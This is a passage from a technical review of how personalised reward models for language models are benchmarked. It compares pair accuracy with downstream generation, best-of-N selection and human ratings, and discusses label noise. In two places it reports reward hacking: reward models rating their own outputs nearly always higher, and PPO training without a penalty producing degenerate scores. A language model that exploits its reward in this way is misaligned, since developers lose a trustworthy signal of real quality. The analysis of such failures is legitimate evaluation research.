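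This can happen because the combined score includes the reward model's rating of every fragment. Suppose the preferred and dispreferred summaries are each four tokens long. The reward model rates the preferred summary 0.1 after the first token, then 0.2, 0.3 and finally 2.0, and rates the dispreferred summary 1.0 after every token. The complete preferred summary has the higher rating, 2.0 against 1.0, so the pair counts as a success for reward-model accuracy. But the fragments' ratings add up to 2.6 for the preferred summary and 4.0 for the dispreferred one. If the language model assigns both summaries the same probability, the pair counts as a failure for policy accuracy.

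The way Rezk and colleagues set λ makes this explanation more likely. For each reward model, they chose the λ that gave the best policy accuracy on the training users, and a very large λ would let the reward model decide almost alone. So if MPU's ratings of fragments had ranked summaries as well as its ratings of complete summaries did, tuning should have brought its policy accuracy close to 77%.

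Rezk and colleagues acknowledge the fragment problem but suspect there is another cause too, because GenARM, a reward model designed to rate individual tokens, also loses accuracy. On Pref-LaMP, its reward-model accuracy is 84%, but its policy accuracy is about 72%. Part of the shortfall against the unguided model may also come from how they calculate the scores. They average the unguided model's log-probabilities over the tokens of a response but add up the guided scores, which puts long responses at a disadvantage.

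Across the methods, Kendall's tau between reward-model accuracy and policy accuracy was 0.31 for the smallest language model and 0.08 and 0.09 for the larger two. With only eight reward models, tau would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.29 even if the two measures were unrelated, so the reported values are compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one. The individual cases are more informative. LoRE shows that a reward model that ranks responses well can also guide decoding well, and MPU shows that we can't tell from pair accuracy when this fails.

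### A reward model that knows nothing about the user

On the real choices in PRISM, Rezk and colleagues found that a reward model shared by all users ranked 77.94% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.34% for the best personalised model, PReF. This comparison used only one test pair for each of 139 users, so the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, roughly as large as the lead. On all the test pairs, the shared model's lead was smaller, at 64.51% to 62.73%.

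A shared model can do well because people agree on much of what makes a response good, while a personalised model has to infer individual differences from a handful of choices. The shared model's accuracy is therefore a baseline for personalised methods, just as the no-description score is for AlignXplore.

Tau between reward-model accuracy and policy accuracy was 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. Rezk and colleagues describe a complete inversion, in which VPL, a method that infers a compact numerical profile of each user, had the highest policy accuracy although its reward-model accuracy was more than 9 points below the shared model's. But VPL led in policy accuracy only with the two smaller language models. With the two larger ones, the shared model was slightly ahead, with 64.51% against 64.03% and 63.79%. With 139 pairs, none of these gaps means much. PReF is a better example of the mismatch because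 it ranked second on reward-model accuracy but had a policy accuracy of only 57 to 59%.

Earlier papers reported success with these methods, and for PReF, the data may explain part of the difference. PReF compares users who judged the same responses, which PRISM's users rarely did, so its developers had GPT-4o-mini simulate the choices. Each of 1,809 pairs received 50 simulated judgements. Rezk and colleagues used the real choices, which are far sparser. They also modified PReF to score one response at a time and left out the ready-made reward model that one version of LoRE relies on. The PRISM results therefore come from harder and somewhat different conditions, and probably don't show these methods at their best.

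### Titles that researchers actually wrote

To test the writing itself, Rezk and colleagues needed users with both recorded preferences and texts of their own. They started from LaMP-5, a collection of abstracts by researchers, paired with the researchers' own titles.

An embedding model finds other abstracts on a similar topic. It turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar numbers. The researcher's own title is the preferred response, and the title of one of the similar abstracts is the dispreferred one. In an early version, a language model wrote the dispreferred titles, but a simple classifier could identify them by recognising machine-written text, without learning anything about preferences. The final dataset has 485 users for training and 126 for testing, with about 49 pairs per user.

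Nobody chose between the two titles in a pair. The dispreferred title also belongs to a different paper, so a model can probably get many pairs right by working out which title fits the abstract. Consistent with this, the shared reward model got 85% without any information about the author, and no personalised model did better.

For the writing test, the language model produced a title for each abstract and ROUGE-1 compared it with the real one. These are the results for the largest language model, with 7 billion parameters:

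| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 51.46% | 70.04% | 45.82 |
| LoRE | 65.60% | 70.97% | 45.97 |
| LoRE-Alt | 84.96% | 66.52% | 41.07 |
| Shared reward model | 84.96% | 69.08% | 45.96 |
| Shared reward model, second version | 84.69% | 78.44% | 38.91 |
| No reward model | – | – | 45.46 |
| Eight of the user's past choices in the prompt | – | 74.74% | 47.42 |
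| Eight past choices on similar topics in the prompt | – | – | 48.90 |

Tau between reward-model accuracy and ROUGE-1 was −0.11, and it was about the same for policy accuracy. Rezk and colleagues describe a "complete decoupling" between ranking and writing, but part of the table could also be explained by the rewards, which may have barely influenced the text in these runs. LoRE and the shared reward model differ by 19 points in accuracy, but their titles score almost exactly the same, as do those of PReF, which ranks pairs at chance level. A reward model with chance accuracy can't be the reason titles improve, so the small gain over the unguided model probably comes from something else in the decoding procedure. Rezk and colleagues also chose λ for Pref-LaMP with a criterion that included ROUGE-1, which would favour a small weight for any reward that damaged the titles. If the rewards had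 little influence, the experiment can't show whether a more accurate one would have steered better.

The result for the second version of the shared reward model is harder to dismiss, because this version averages ratings over all the tokens of a response and its reward clearly changed the writing. Its combined score ranked recorded titles better than any other method in the table, but the titles it produced were 6.5 points worse than the unguided model's. So a score that is good at recognising real titles can still be a poor guide for writing them.

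LoRE-Alt, a version of LoRE with a different training procedure, had a standard deviation between training runs of 8.4 points in ROUGE-1 but only half a point in reward-model accuracy. Two runs at about 46 and one at about 31 would produce its average ROUGE-1 and this spread, so at least one run probably went badly wrong. A developer who had looked only at held-out pairs would have had no reason to suspect it.

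Rezk and colleagues also tested a common alternative to held-out pairs, which is to score the generated text with the same reward model that guided it. The shared reward model scored its own titles above the unguided ones in 99.9% of cases. GenARM did the same in 99.8%, although its titles were slightly less similar to the real titles than the unguided ones were. This is reward hacking, and a test on held-out pairs avoids it because the method being tested didn't write the responses.

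In-context learning, the simplest method, produced the titles closest to the real ones. It puts some of the user's past choices into the prompt for the language model to imitate, without a reward model. When the examples were about similar topics, ROUGE-1 was almost 3 points higher than with the best reward model. This only worked for larger language models. With 500 million parameters, the examples lowered the score slightly, from 40.32 to 39.95. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from personalization, because the comparison doesn't include titles by other researchers, which would also have shown the model what an academic title looks like.

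### Choosing among complete responses

If rating fragments is the main problem, pair accuracy should predict outcomes better when the reward model only has to rate complete responses. Wen and colleagues used reward models in place of users. For best-of-N sampling, they found a Kendall's tau of 0.66 between pair accuracy and the outcome, far above the 0.08 to 0.31 on TLDR. Picking the most accurate of their nine reward models would usually have given a result near the top, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.63, where always picking the best would score 1 and always picking the second best would score 0.5. Their reward models also differed less in design and more in the quality of their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fragments.

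There is a mathematical reason to expect a close link in this case. *Test-Time Personalization*, by Zhang and He (2026), gives a formula for the expected true reward of the response that a reward model selects from N candidates:

expected reward ≈ μ + ρ × σ × c√(ln N).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the candidates' true rewards, c is a constant, and ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true rewards. A perfect selector has a correlation of 1, so a reward model achieves a fraction ρ of a perfect selector's gain.

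Pair accuracy can be converted into ρ under one extra assumption, that scores and true rewards follow a joint normal distribution. For two candidates drawn at random, the probability that the reward model ranks them correctly is then 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Solving for ρ gives

share of the perfect selector's gain = sin(π × (pair accuracy − 1/2)).

| Pair accuracy on random pairs of candidates | Share of the perfect selector's gain |
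|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |

In this idealised case, a developer could determine the benefit directly from the pair accuracy. But this only works when the pairs come from the pool that the system will choose from, so it doesn't work for Pref-LaMP's pairs of real titles.

Real reward models also depart from the normal distribution, especially among the candidates with the highest scores. Wen and colleagues found that choosing from more candidates eventually lowered the true reward with some reward models but not with others that were about as accurate. Zhang and He trained two reward models to score news headlines. Both models' scores had a correlation of 0.916 with the headlines' measured quality, but one model had extra training in ranking the better candidates. The headlines it selected scored 0.179 on ROUGE, against 0.156 for those the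 other model selected.

A selector that always picked the best title would raise scores substantially. Zhang and He had a language model write 30 titles for each abstract in LaMP-5, the source of Pref-LaMP, and scored each title against the real one using the average of two ROUGE scores. When the prompt contained a description of the user's style, a randomly chosen title scored 0.381 and the best of the 30 scored 0.477. When examples of the user's past titles were added to the prompt, these scores rose to 0.584 and 0.689. The gain from picking the best title was about 0.1 in both cases, so the language model often writes a title much closer to the real one than the title a user would normally get.

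A reward model that Zhang and He trained on all users together achieved none of this gain. Its selections scored 0.376 and 0.563, slightly worse than random ones. In their main experiment on the same task, it tended to give worse titles higher scores for 46% of the abstracts, and so to select worse titles for them than random choice would have.

They had more success with a reward model for each user that predicts a range of likely scores instead of a single number. During training, the model can give less weight to examples it can't fit, so it's less likely to learn accidental patterns. It captured 51% and 60% of the gain on titles, and up to 84% on product reviews.

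Ma, Zhang and Zhao reached a similar result with 64 candidates and nine datasets in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026). They tried four general reward models of about 8 billion parameters each, all with access to the user's past texts. On academic titles, the best of the four captured 2% of the perfect selector's gain, which by the formula above corresponds to an accuracy of less than 51% on random pairs of candidates. The best result on any dataset was 23%. On three datasets of long answers to questions, the selected answer was no better than a single sample. A network with 30 million parameters, trained on the language model's own candidates, captured between 12% and 66% of that gain.

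These experiments also weaken Rezk and colleagues' case against best-of-N sampling. Generating 64 short candidates took 0.65 seconds. Scoring them with a large reward model took 2.4 seconds on average, but a 2.8-million-parameter version of the small network took about a tenth of a millisecond because it reuses calculations made during generation.

Ma and colleagues also tested personalised methods that had performed poorly in reward-guided decoding. They trained each method on pairs of responses from the same language model, with the one closer to the user's own text marked as preferred, and then had it choose among 64 complete explanations of why a product would suit a user. On Amazon data, VPL's selections scored 0.263 on ROUGE-L, a version of the metric that takes word order into account, while PReF's scored 0.260 and LoRE's 0.250. A judging model that chose almost at random scored 0.196.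 Learning from pairs may therefore still be useful despite the weak results of VPL and PReF on TLDR, which seem to depend on which pairs the method learns from and whether it has to rate partial responses. This is a reason to choose test pairs with the later task in mind, as some newer benchmarks do.

Good selections are still not evidence of good preference inference. When Ma and colleagues gave the trained methods another user's profile, ROUGE-L changed by at most 0.0008. The prompt already contained information about the user, so the candidates were personalised before selection began. The selector only had to pick the best-matching text, and whose profile it had hardly mattered for that.

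### One real title as the standard

All of these writing results are based on how similar a new text is to one the user wrote. Similarity is useful evidence because it can be measured without a reward model, but it doesn't show whether the user would be satisfied. A title that reversed a paper's finding by omitting the word "not" would still get a nearly perfect score, and a title the author would have liked better than her own could get a poor one.

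Which candidate is best also depends on the metric. Ma and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with BLEU, which counts short sequences of shared words. Both metrics compare a candidate with the same real title, yet the top-scoring candidate out of 64 was the same for only 31% of abstracts. Part of the perfect selector's gain is therefore specific to the metric used for selection. The small network was trained only on ROUGE-L, but its selections had higher BLEU scores than those of the four general reward models on all nine datasets, so it learned more than the quirks of one metric.

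Zhang and He found a correlation of only 0.10 between ROUGE and the ratings of a large language model that had read examples of the journalist's past headlines. When they mixed the journalist's real headline in with the generated ones, the model ranked it 12.7 out of 30 on average, where a random order would have given 15.5. They conclude that general language models can't pick up a person's style from a few examples. Some of the generated headlines may also have been better than the real one, perhaps even in the journalist's opinion. Neither ROUGE nor the model's ratings can show whether they were, and nobody asked the journalists.

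## Personalized RewardBench: building pairs so that the score predicts later performance

In Pref-LaMP, a model can often pick the preferred title by checking which one fits the abstract, without knowing anything about the author. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tries to rule out that shortcut. For each of 2,830 users, a language model wrote two competent answers to the same question, one that meets the user's stated needs and one that avoids meeting them.

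Personalized RewardBench, released in April 2026, calls accuracy on its benchmark "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer another model's writing. Accurate prediction would let developers skip the much more expensive step of generating and grading new responses with every candidate reward model. The benchmark's pairs improve on earlier ones in some ways, but the evidence comes from only six reward models and is far too weak to support the claim.

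### One response that meets the user's needs and one that avoids them

The questions come from *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025), a collection of questions about arts, lifestyle and society, together with each asker's earlier questions. Askers usually explain their questions at length, and the key points of the explanation serve as the criteria for a good answer (*Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization*, 2026). Test questions have about five criteria on average.

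One user asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The criteria include communication with the supervisor, a comparison of methodologies, and the effect on productivity. To produce the preferred response, the language model receives the question, up to ten of the user's earlier posts, and the criteria. For the dispreferred response, it receives the same material, but the prompt presents the criteria as things the user does not want. Each response is limited to 100 words. Here, the preferred response recommends talking openly with the supervisor and changing methodology. The dispreferred one recommends moving towards a newer discipline and doesn't mention the supervisor.

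Unlike the labels in AlignX, the criteria are based on what a real person wrote about her own question. But she never saw either response, and the criteria describe what she needed on one occasion, which may have little to do with her general tastes. The benchmark has only one question per user, so it can't test whether a preference inferred from one choice also holds for the next.

Five annotators, none of whom were the users, rated the responses on a scale from 1 to 5. Preferred responses averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 for meeting the criteria, and dispreferred ones between 1.44 and 1.49. The dispreferred responses also scored lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness in all three subject areas, although Ma, Gao and colleagues conclude that the responses are equally good in general and differ only in personal fit. These gaps are small compared with the one in personal fit. The largest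 was in helpfulness on questions about society, at 4.30 against 4.97. The PhD example suggests why the dispreferred responses scored lower. If someone asks whether to tell her supervisor, an answer that ignores the supervisor is less helpful whatever her tastes.

### How far a model gets without knowing the user

Gemini-3-Flash achieved the best result on the benchmark, 75.94%, on the lifestyle questions without any information about the user. Most of the general reward models, also without user information, were right in 60 to 75% of pairs. Ma, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this is well above chance and explain that personal criteria partly overlap with what most readers want.

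When Gemini-3-Flash received the criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. This shows that the labels are consistent and that a near-perfect score is possible, which is an advantage of constructed pairs. Ma, Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences. But a model would have to infer those preferences from the user's earlier posts, and a student's old questions may not reveal what she needs to know about her supervisor today.

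User history had mixed effects on accuracy. Adding a user's earlier posts to the input of general reward models lowered their accuracy, probably because they had not been trained on such input. Using a separate model to predict the criteria from the question and the history made up for this loss, and accuracy was often higher than without history. But that model could have predicted many of the criteria from the question alone, so it's unclear how much the history contributed. For reward models trained for personalisation, a summary of the user's history raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons when the underlying model had 8 billion parameters, but in only 5 of 15 when it had 3 billion. The history does seem to contain useful information, since Salemi and Zamani report that giving models the personal context improved generated answers by up to 39%.

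When pairs are constructed, the generating model may also leave traces of its instructions in the style of the responses. Ma, Gao and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and it identified preferred responses with 61 to 65% accuracy. A classifier that used sentence length, punctuation and similar features did about as well. The researchers take this as evidence that style can't reliably separate the responses, but 65% is well above chance. On the arts questions it is also higher than the accuracy of four of the six reward models in their later experiment.

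That doesn't prove that the reward models rely on style, because the classifier was trained on this benchmark and they were not. In a better test, a language model paraphrased every response, and the reward models' accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points. This suggests that they respond mostly to content. But the accuracies reported for the original responses in this test differ from those in the main results by up to 6.5 points, an unexplained discrepancy larger than the effect of paraphrasing.

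Deliberate flaws may also be easier to detect than natural ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared wrong answers from models told to make subtle factual errors with wrong answers from models that hadn't been told to make errors. Reward models had more trouble with the natural errors. The same could be true of personal fit, since an assistant that misjudges a user won't normally avoid all her criteria.

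### Six reward models, ranked twice

To test whether accuracy predicts later performance, Ma, Gao and colleagues used six general reward models to guide Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model. In one experiment, each reward model chose the best of 16 responses to every question. In the other, they trained the language model with PPO, using each reward model's scores, and it then answered each question once. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, simulated the user and graded how well the answers covered the criteria. The table shows averages over the three subject areas, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. Without any reward model, the small model scored 0.136.

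| Reward model | Pair accuracy | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork, 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork, 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork, 3B | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Spearman's rho between accuracy and the outcome was 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for PPO. Weighted tau, a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was 0.34 for best-of-N sampling and 0.48 for PPO.

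Six models can be ranked in 720 orders. If accuracy were unrelated to the outcome, every order would be equally likely, and 237 of them (33%) would give a rho of at least 0.26, while 25% would give a rho of at least 0.37. With six models, a correlation has to be about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A correlation of 0.3 would be significant only with more than 40 reward models. The experiment therefore provides hardly any evidence that the benchmark is a good predictor, though it doesn't rule that out.

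Ma, Gao and colleagues say that the rankings are statistically robust and report confidence intervals of about ±3 percentage points for each model's accuracy in each subject area. But precise accuracy scores for only six models can't establish whether higher accuracy predicts better later performance. The accuracy ranking isn't settled either, because the intervals for five of the six models overlap on lifestyle questions.

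The main reason for the low correlation is the smallest InternLM2 model. It has by far the lowest accuracy, and on the arts questions it picked the preferred response in only 48.5% of pairs. Yet it came second in both experiments, and training on its scores raised the language model's result on those questions from 0.123 to 0.299. A developer who relied on the benchmark would have discarded this model first. Without it, rho would be 0.7 for best-of-N sampling and 0.9 for PPO. But there is no good reason to leave it out, and with five models even 0.9 is not statistically significant.

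The most accurate reward model produced the best results in both experiments. This matters to a developer who only wants to choose one model, although it would happen by chance one time in six. It also explains the benchmark's most impressive figures, NDCG scores of 0.92 and 0.93 out of 1. NDCG measures ranking quality, and with six models and the formula used here, placing the best model first is enough for two thirds of the maximum score.

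The two experiments' rankings of the six reward models correlate much more strongly with each other (rho = 0.94) than either does with the ranking by accuracy. Some reward models therefore do seem to be better guides than others, for reasons that pair accuracy doesn't measure. Length may be one reason, because the grader gives credit for each criterion an answer covers. A reward model that favours long answers touching on many points could do well even if its scores don't reflect what the user wants.

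Another is that the recorded responses are very different from those the small model writes. The same grader gave the benchmark's preferred responses an average of 0.86 and the dispreferred ones, which were written to avoid the criteria, 0.39. The best result for answers selected by the reward models in the best-of-16 experiment was 0.226. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicts results better when the test pairs match the range of quality in which the system has to choose, and the benchmark's pairs are well above that range.

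The PPO results also depend on an unusual setting. Developers normally penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, but Ma, Gao and colleagues set this penalty to zero. With two of the reward models, training lowered the language model's average score. With Skywork 8B, the trained model scored 0.361 on lifestyle questions and 0.022 on questions about society. These results look like reward hacking, and held-out pairs contain few, if any, of the strange responses that such training can produce.

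### The same criteria on both sides

The same criteria determine both the preferred response in each pair and the grades for the new responses. This makes a correlation easier to find, because both measures reward coverage of the same points for the same users. If the criteria leave out something the users care about, neither measure will show it.

Ma, Gao and colleagues defend the grader by comparing it with the human annotators on all 2,830 pairs. The grader and the annotators preferred the same response or agreed on a tie in 97.5% of the pairs, and preferred opposite responses in only nine. But the pairs were built so that one response covers the criteria much better than the other, and the annotators also worked from those criteria. Telling such responses apart is easier than ranking the small model's answers, for which the six average scores after best-of-N sampling range only from 0.179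 to 0.226.

In their experiments with 64 candidates, Ma, Zhang and Zhao used the preferred responses as the reference answers for the three long-form question-answering datasets. On those datasets, "similar to the user's own text" therefore meant similar to text that a language model had written to satisfy the criteria.

### Pairs that real users chose

Ma, Gao and colleagues also ranked the six reward models by accuracy on two older sets of pairs. The rho between accuracy and the later results was 0.09 for both sets under best-of-N sampling, and 0.03 and 0.14 under PPO. Weighted tau ranged from −0.15 to 0.09. The new benchmark did better on every measure, but with only six models the difference is fragile. If the two most accurate models, which are 2.4 points apart, swapped places, the new benchmark's rho for best-of-N sampling would fall from 0.26 to 0.03. Researchers often report improvements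 about the size of that 2.4-point gap. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports an average improvement of 2.31% on benchmarks for personalised reward models.

The comparison also favours the new benchmark because the later test used the same questions, users and criteria. The older sets record other people's choices on other subjects. Both come from the similarly named PersonalRewardBench, which Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) assembled in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. One set has 1,338 pairs from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The other has 16,705 pairs from 723 participants in PRISM.

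Ryan and colleagues kept only questions that a language model rated as suitable for personalisation and users with at least five pairs. They also kept only pairs on which five judging models strongly disagreed, which removes many pairs that general taste would decide. But judging models may also disagree when two responses are about equally good, so the filter probably keeps many choices that the user made almost at random.

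A low score on these sets is therefore hard to interpret. On the Chatbot Arena pairs, a judging model with 70 billion parameters reached 56.7% without information about the user and 62.0% with a description of the user and some of her past choices, each with a margin of error of about 4 points. A reward model trained on other users' choices, with no personalisation, reached 71.5%. Adding descriptions raised this to 72.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. No one knows how high a perfect model would score, because nobody recorded why the users chose as they did. Constructed pairs solve this problem by fixing the reason in advance, but the user no longer makes the choice.

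Recorded pairs allow a modest check on the descriptions. Ryan and colleagues compared the descriptions inferred from PRISM participants' choices with the sentence or two each participant had written about what they wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini judged the best descriptions a strong match for the right user in 56% of cases and for a random user in about 46%. The inferred descriptions contain some information about the individual, but apparently not much.

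### What a larger test of general reward models found

Malik and colleagues tested the link between accuracy and later performance on a much larger scale, though without personalisation. Their benchmark, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing usually scores 25% instead of the 50% expected with pairs. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses on tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other skills. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on these tests, and with this many reward models, chance isn't a plausible explanation.

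Malik and colleagues deliberately used a fairly weak language model to generate the candidate responses, because stronger models answered so many questions correctly that the reward model's selection mattered less. The correlation of 0.87 therefore applies to candidates that differ clearly in quality, and may not hold for an assistant choosing among several correct answers for a particular user.

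The PPO experiments used 17 reward models and gave a very different picture. The language model scored 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Benchmark accuracy | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the same model family as the language model | 50–69% | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three poor ones from the same family | 6–42% | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the same family, trained on different prompts | 66–67% | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
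| Three from a different starting model | 69–73% | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Very low accuracy was a warning sign, but among the nine reward models in the top row, differences in accuracy between 50 and 69% made almost no difference. The three most accurate models were the best at choosing among finished responses, yet training with them barely improved the language model. Across all 17 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and the PPO result is about −0.04. Malik and colleagues call accuracy necessary but not sufficient for successful training, and advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

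Other benchmarks show the same pattern. Malik and colleagues found it in three more collections of pairs, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse results after reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues had also found a closer link for best-of-N sampling than for PPO. Personalized RewardBench is the exception. Its correlation is slightly higher for PPO, but with only six models, having one more or one fewer out of place could account for the difference.

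## Human ratings as a check on recorded labels and simulated users

In the three cases so far, metrics and language models, not people, graded the new responses. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, paid people to rate personalised responses and gave the same task to five language models. The people rated the responses lower than any of the models did.

### Three raters and 47 users

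The users are people whose conversations with ChatGPT appear in WildChat, a public collection. A language model extracted short statements about each of them, much like the lines of a preference description. Three raters from Prolific, a platform for paid study participants, then judged three stages of personalisation:

| Stage | What the raters decided | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Does the conversation support this statement about the user? | 5,949 |
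| Relevance | Should the statement affect the answer to a new prompt? | 11,919 |
| Response | Given the statement, is the personalised response better than a generic one? | 1,101 |

In the extraction stage, raters doubted or rejected an additional 22% of statements when the conversations were real instead of synthetic. The most common extraction mistake was generalising from too little evidence, such as concluding from one translation request that a user is learning French.

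In the relevance stage, each human rater marked about 20% of the statements as relevant, while the language models marked 40 to 60%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.60 between two models, 0.43 between two raters and 0.30 between a model and a rater. Models can therefore agree with one another and still be wrong about people, so the fact that AlignXplore's three judges ranked the methods in the same order is weaker evidence that the ranking is correct.

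In the response stage, the raters used a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the personalised response. They rated the personalised response no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases.

| Judge | Average rating | Spearman's rho with the raters' average |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.18 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
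| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

Llama-3.3-70B is the best of the five at ordering the responses but the worst at judging whether personalisation helped. A developer could perhaps use it to choose between two personalisation methods, but it would badly mislead them about whether to personalise.

Zhang and colleagues also trained three small reward models on the human ratings. The models reached a correlation of only about 0.3, similar to the stronger language-model judges. The raters' correlation with one another was 0.325, but a model can exceed that figure when predicting the average of three ratings, because the average is less noisy than a single rating. If we treat these figures as ordinary correlations, a fourth rater would be expected to reach about 0.44 with the average of the other three, and a perfect predictor of what the raters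 have in common would reach about 0.77. By this estimate, the reward models are somewhat worse than another rater and far below the maximum.

The raters saw statements about a WildChat user and said which of two responses was preferable in light of each statement, but the user never saw either response. All three raters were judging for the same user, so their disagreements can't reflect differences between users and must come from different guesses about the user, the raters' own tastes, or inattention. Zhang and colleagues write that, ideally, the person a response is personalised for should judge it.

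Agreement can be much higher when the task is easier. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a language-model judge matched the majority of nine computer science students in 90% of cases. But the students chose the response that was more personalised and useful for a given profile. They might choose a response that mentions the user's interests in every paragraph, even if it would annoy the user.

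### What unreliable labels do to pair accuracy

Suppose a share e of the labels in a set of held-out pairs is wrong, at random, and a method picks the response the user really prefers in a share a of the pairs. The method scores a point when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With e = 0.2 and a = 0.9, this gives 0.72 + 0.02 = 74%. A perfect method would score 80%, and any method that scored much higher would have to be predicting the errors.

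The formula equals e + a(1 − 2e). With 20% of labels wrong, each point of true accuracy adds only 0.6 points to the measured score, so a true lead of 5 points shrinks to 3. When two methods are tested on the same pairs, detecting that smaller difference with the same confidence takes about 2.8 times as many pairs. The better method still scores higher on average.

Random label errors do less harm in training data than in test data, because they tend to cancel out in training. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models were fairly robust even when 30% of their training labels were flipped. A reward model can therefore be more accurate than the labels it learned from, but a test with labels of the same quality won't show this.

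Real labelling errors are not entirely random. People make more of them on close pairs, where they matter little for online reward. Shared biases are worse because a method gets credit for learning them, as it would if most annotators favoured long responses regardless of what they needed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also raises the possibility that labels shift with the rater's state at the time instead of varying around a stable preference. Datasets rarely record the information researchers would need to check this.

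### Different tastes and inconsistent answers

If two users choose differently between the same responses, personalisation should capture the difference. But one user may also choose differently on Monday and Thursday for no particular reason, and no description of her can predict that. With only one label per user and pair, the two kinds of variation look the same.

Agreement between people, the usual measure of label quality, doesn't separate noise from real differences in preference. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the source of the TLDR summaries, hired labellers agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement from 72% to 77%. This is a sensible way to reduce noise for a general reward model, but for a personalised one it would also remove the differences that the model is supposed to learn.

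Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, set out to measure both quantities in three datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs on which any user disagreed | Pairs on which at least 30% opposed the majority | Consistency of one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups (synthetic) | 100% | 98% | 1 |
| Personal-LLM (reward models as users) | 87% | 16% | 1 |
| TLDR (five human annotators) | 49% | 27% | ? |

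The two synthetic datasets are perfectly consistent because of how they were made. Dong and colleagues added the question mark because the human annotators did not judge the same pair twice. Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9.

Without that number, the disagreement in TLDR is hard to interpret. If all five annotators had identical tastes, judged every pair, and each gave the wrong label 13% of the time, at least one would disagree with the others on half of the pairs, almost exactly as in the data. But they would split three to two on only 13% of pairs, compared with 27% in the data. The higher rate suggests either some real differences in taste or errors that cluster on close pairs.

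*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) gives a rough estimate of how consistent people's ratings are. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history, where one response drew on memories of the user and the other did not. Ten participants repeated 75 of their judgements three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had originally called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

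To convert this into a share of wrong labels, suppose each answer independently departs from a stable preference with probability e. Two answers match if both are right or both are wrong:

repeat agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

Agreement of 68% gives e = 0.2, the value used in the example above, so a perfect method's ceiling is 80%. The ceiling is higher than the agreement rate because the method is compared with one noisy answer, while the repeat test compares two noisy answers with each other.

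With 75 comparisons, e could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 31%. It may be an overestimate, because answering "about the same" the second time apparently counted as switching, and some participants may have changed their minds. But the researchers had selected pairs whose responses differed substantially, so people might be less consistent on ordinary pairs.

PRISM also provides indirect evidence. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same annotator gave on similar prompts and found that large inconsistencies were routine for typical annotators. This is weaker evidence than a repeated judgement, because similar prompts can deserve different scores.

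Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between the accuracy of a reward model shared by all users and the highest accuracy that each user's consistency allows. In their experiments, personalisation helped most on P-Soups, where the gap is largest, and hardly at all on TLDR.

The size of the gap can depend almost entirely on e, the unknown share of labels that are wrong. On the Chatbot Arena pairs that Ryan and colleagues assembled, a reward model with no personalisation was right 71.5% of the time. If 20% of the labels are wrong, its true accuracy is about 86%, and personalisation could still add a good deal. If 28% are wrong, its true accuracy is 99%, which leaves almost nothing to infer about individual users. A few hundred repeated judgements would narrow the estimate of e and cost far less than a live test of every new method.

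### A simulated user that answers from a held-out text

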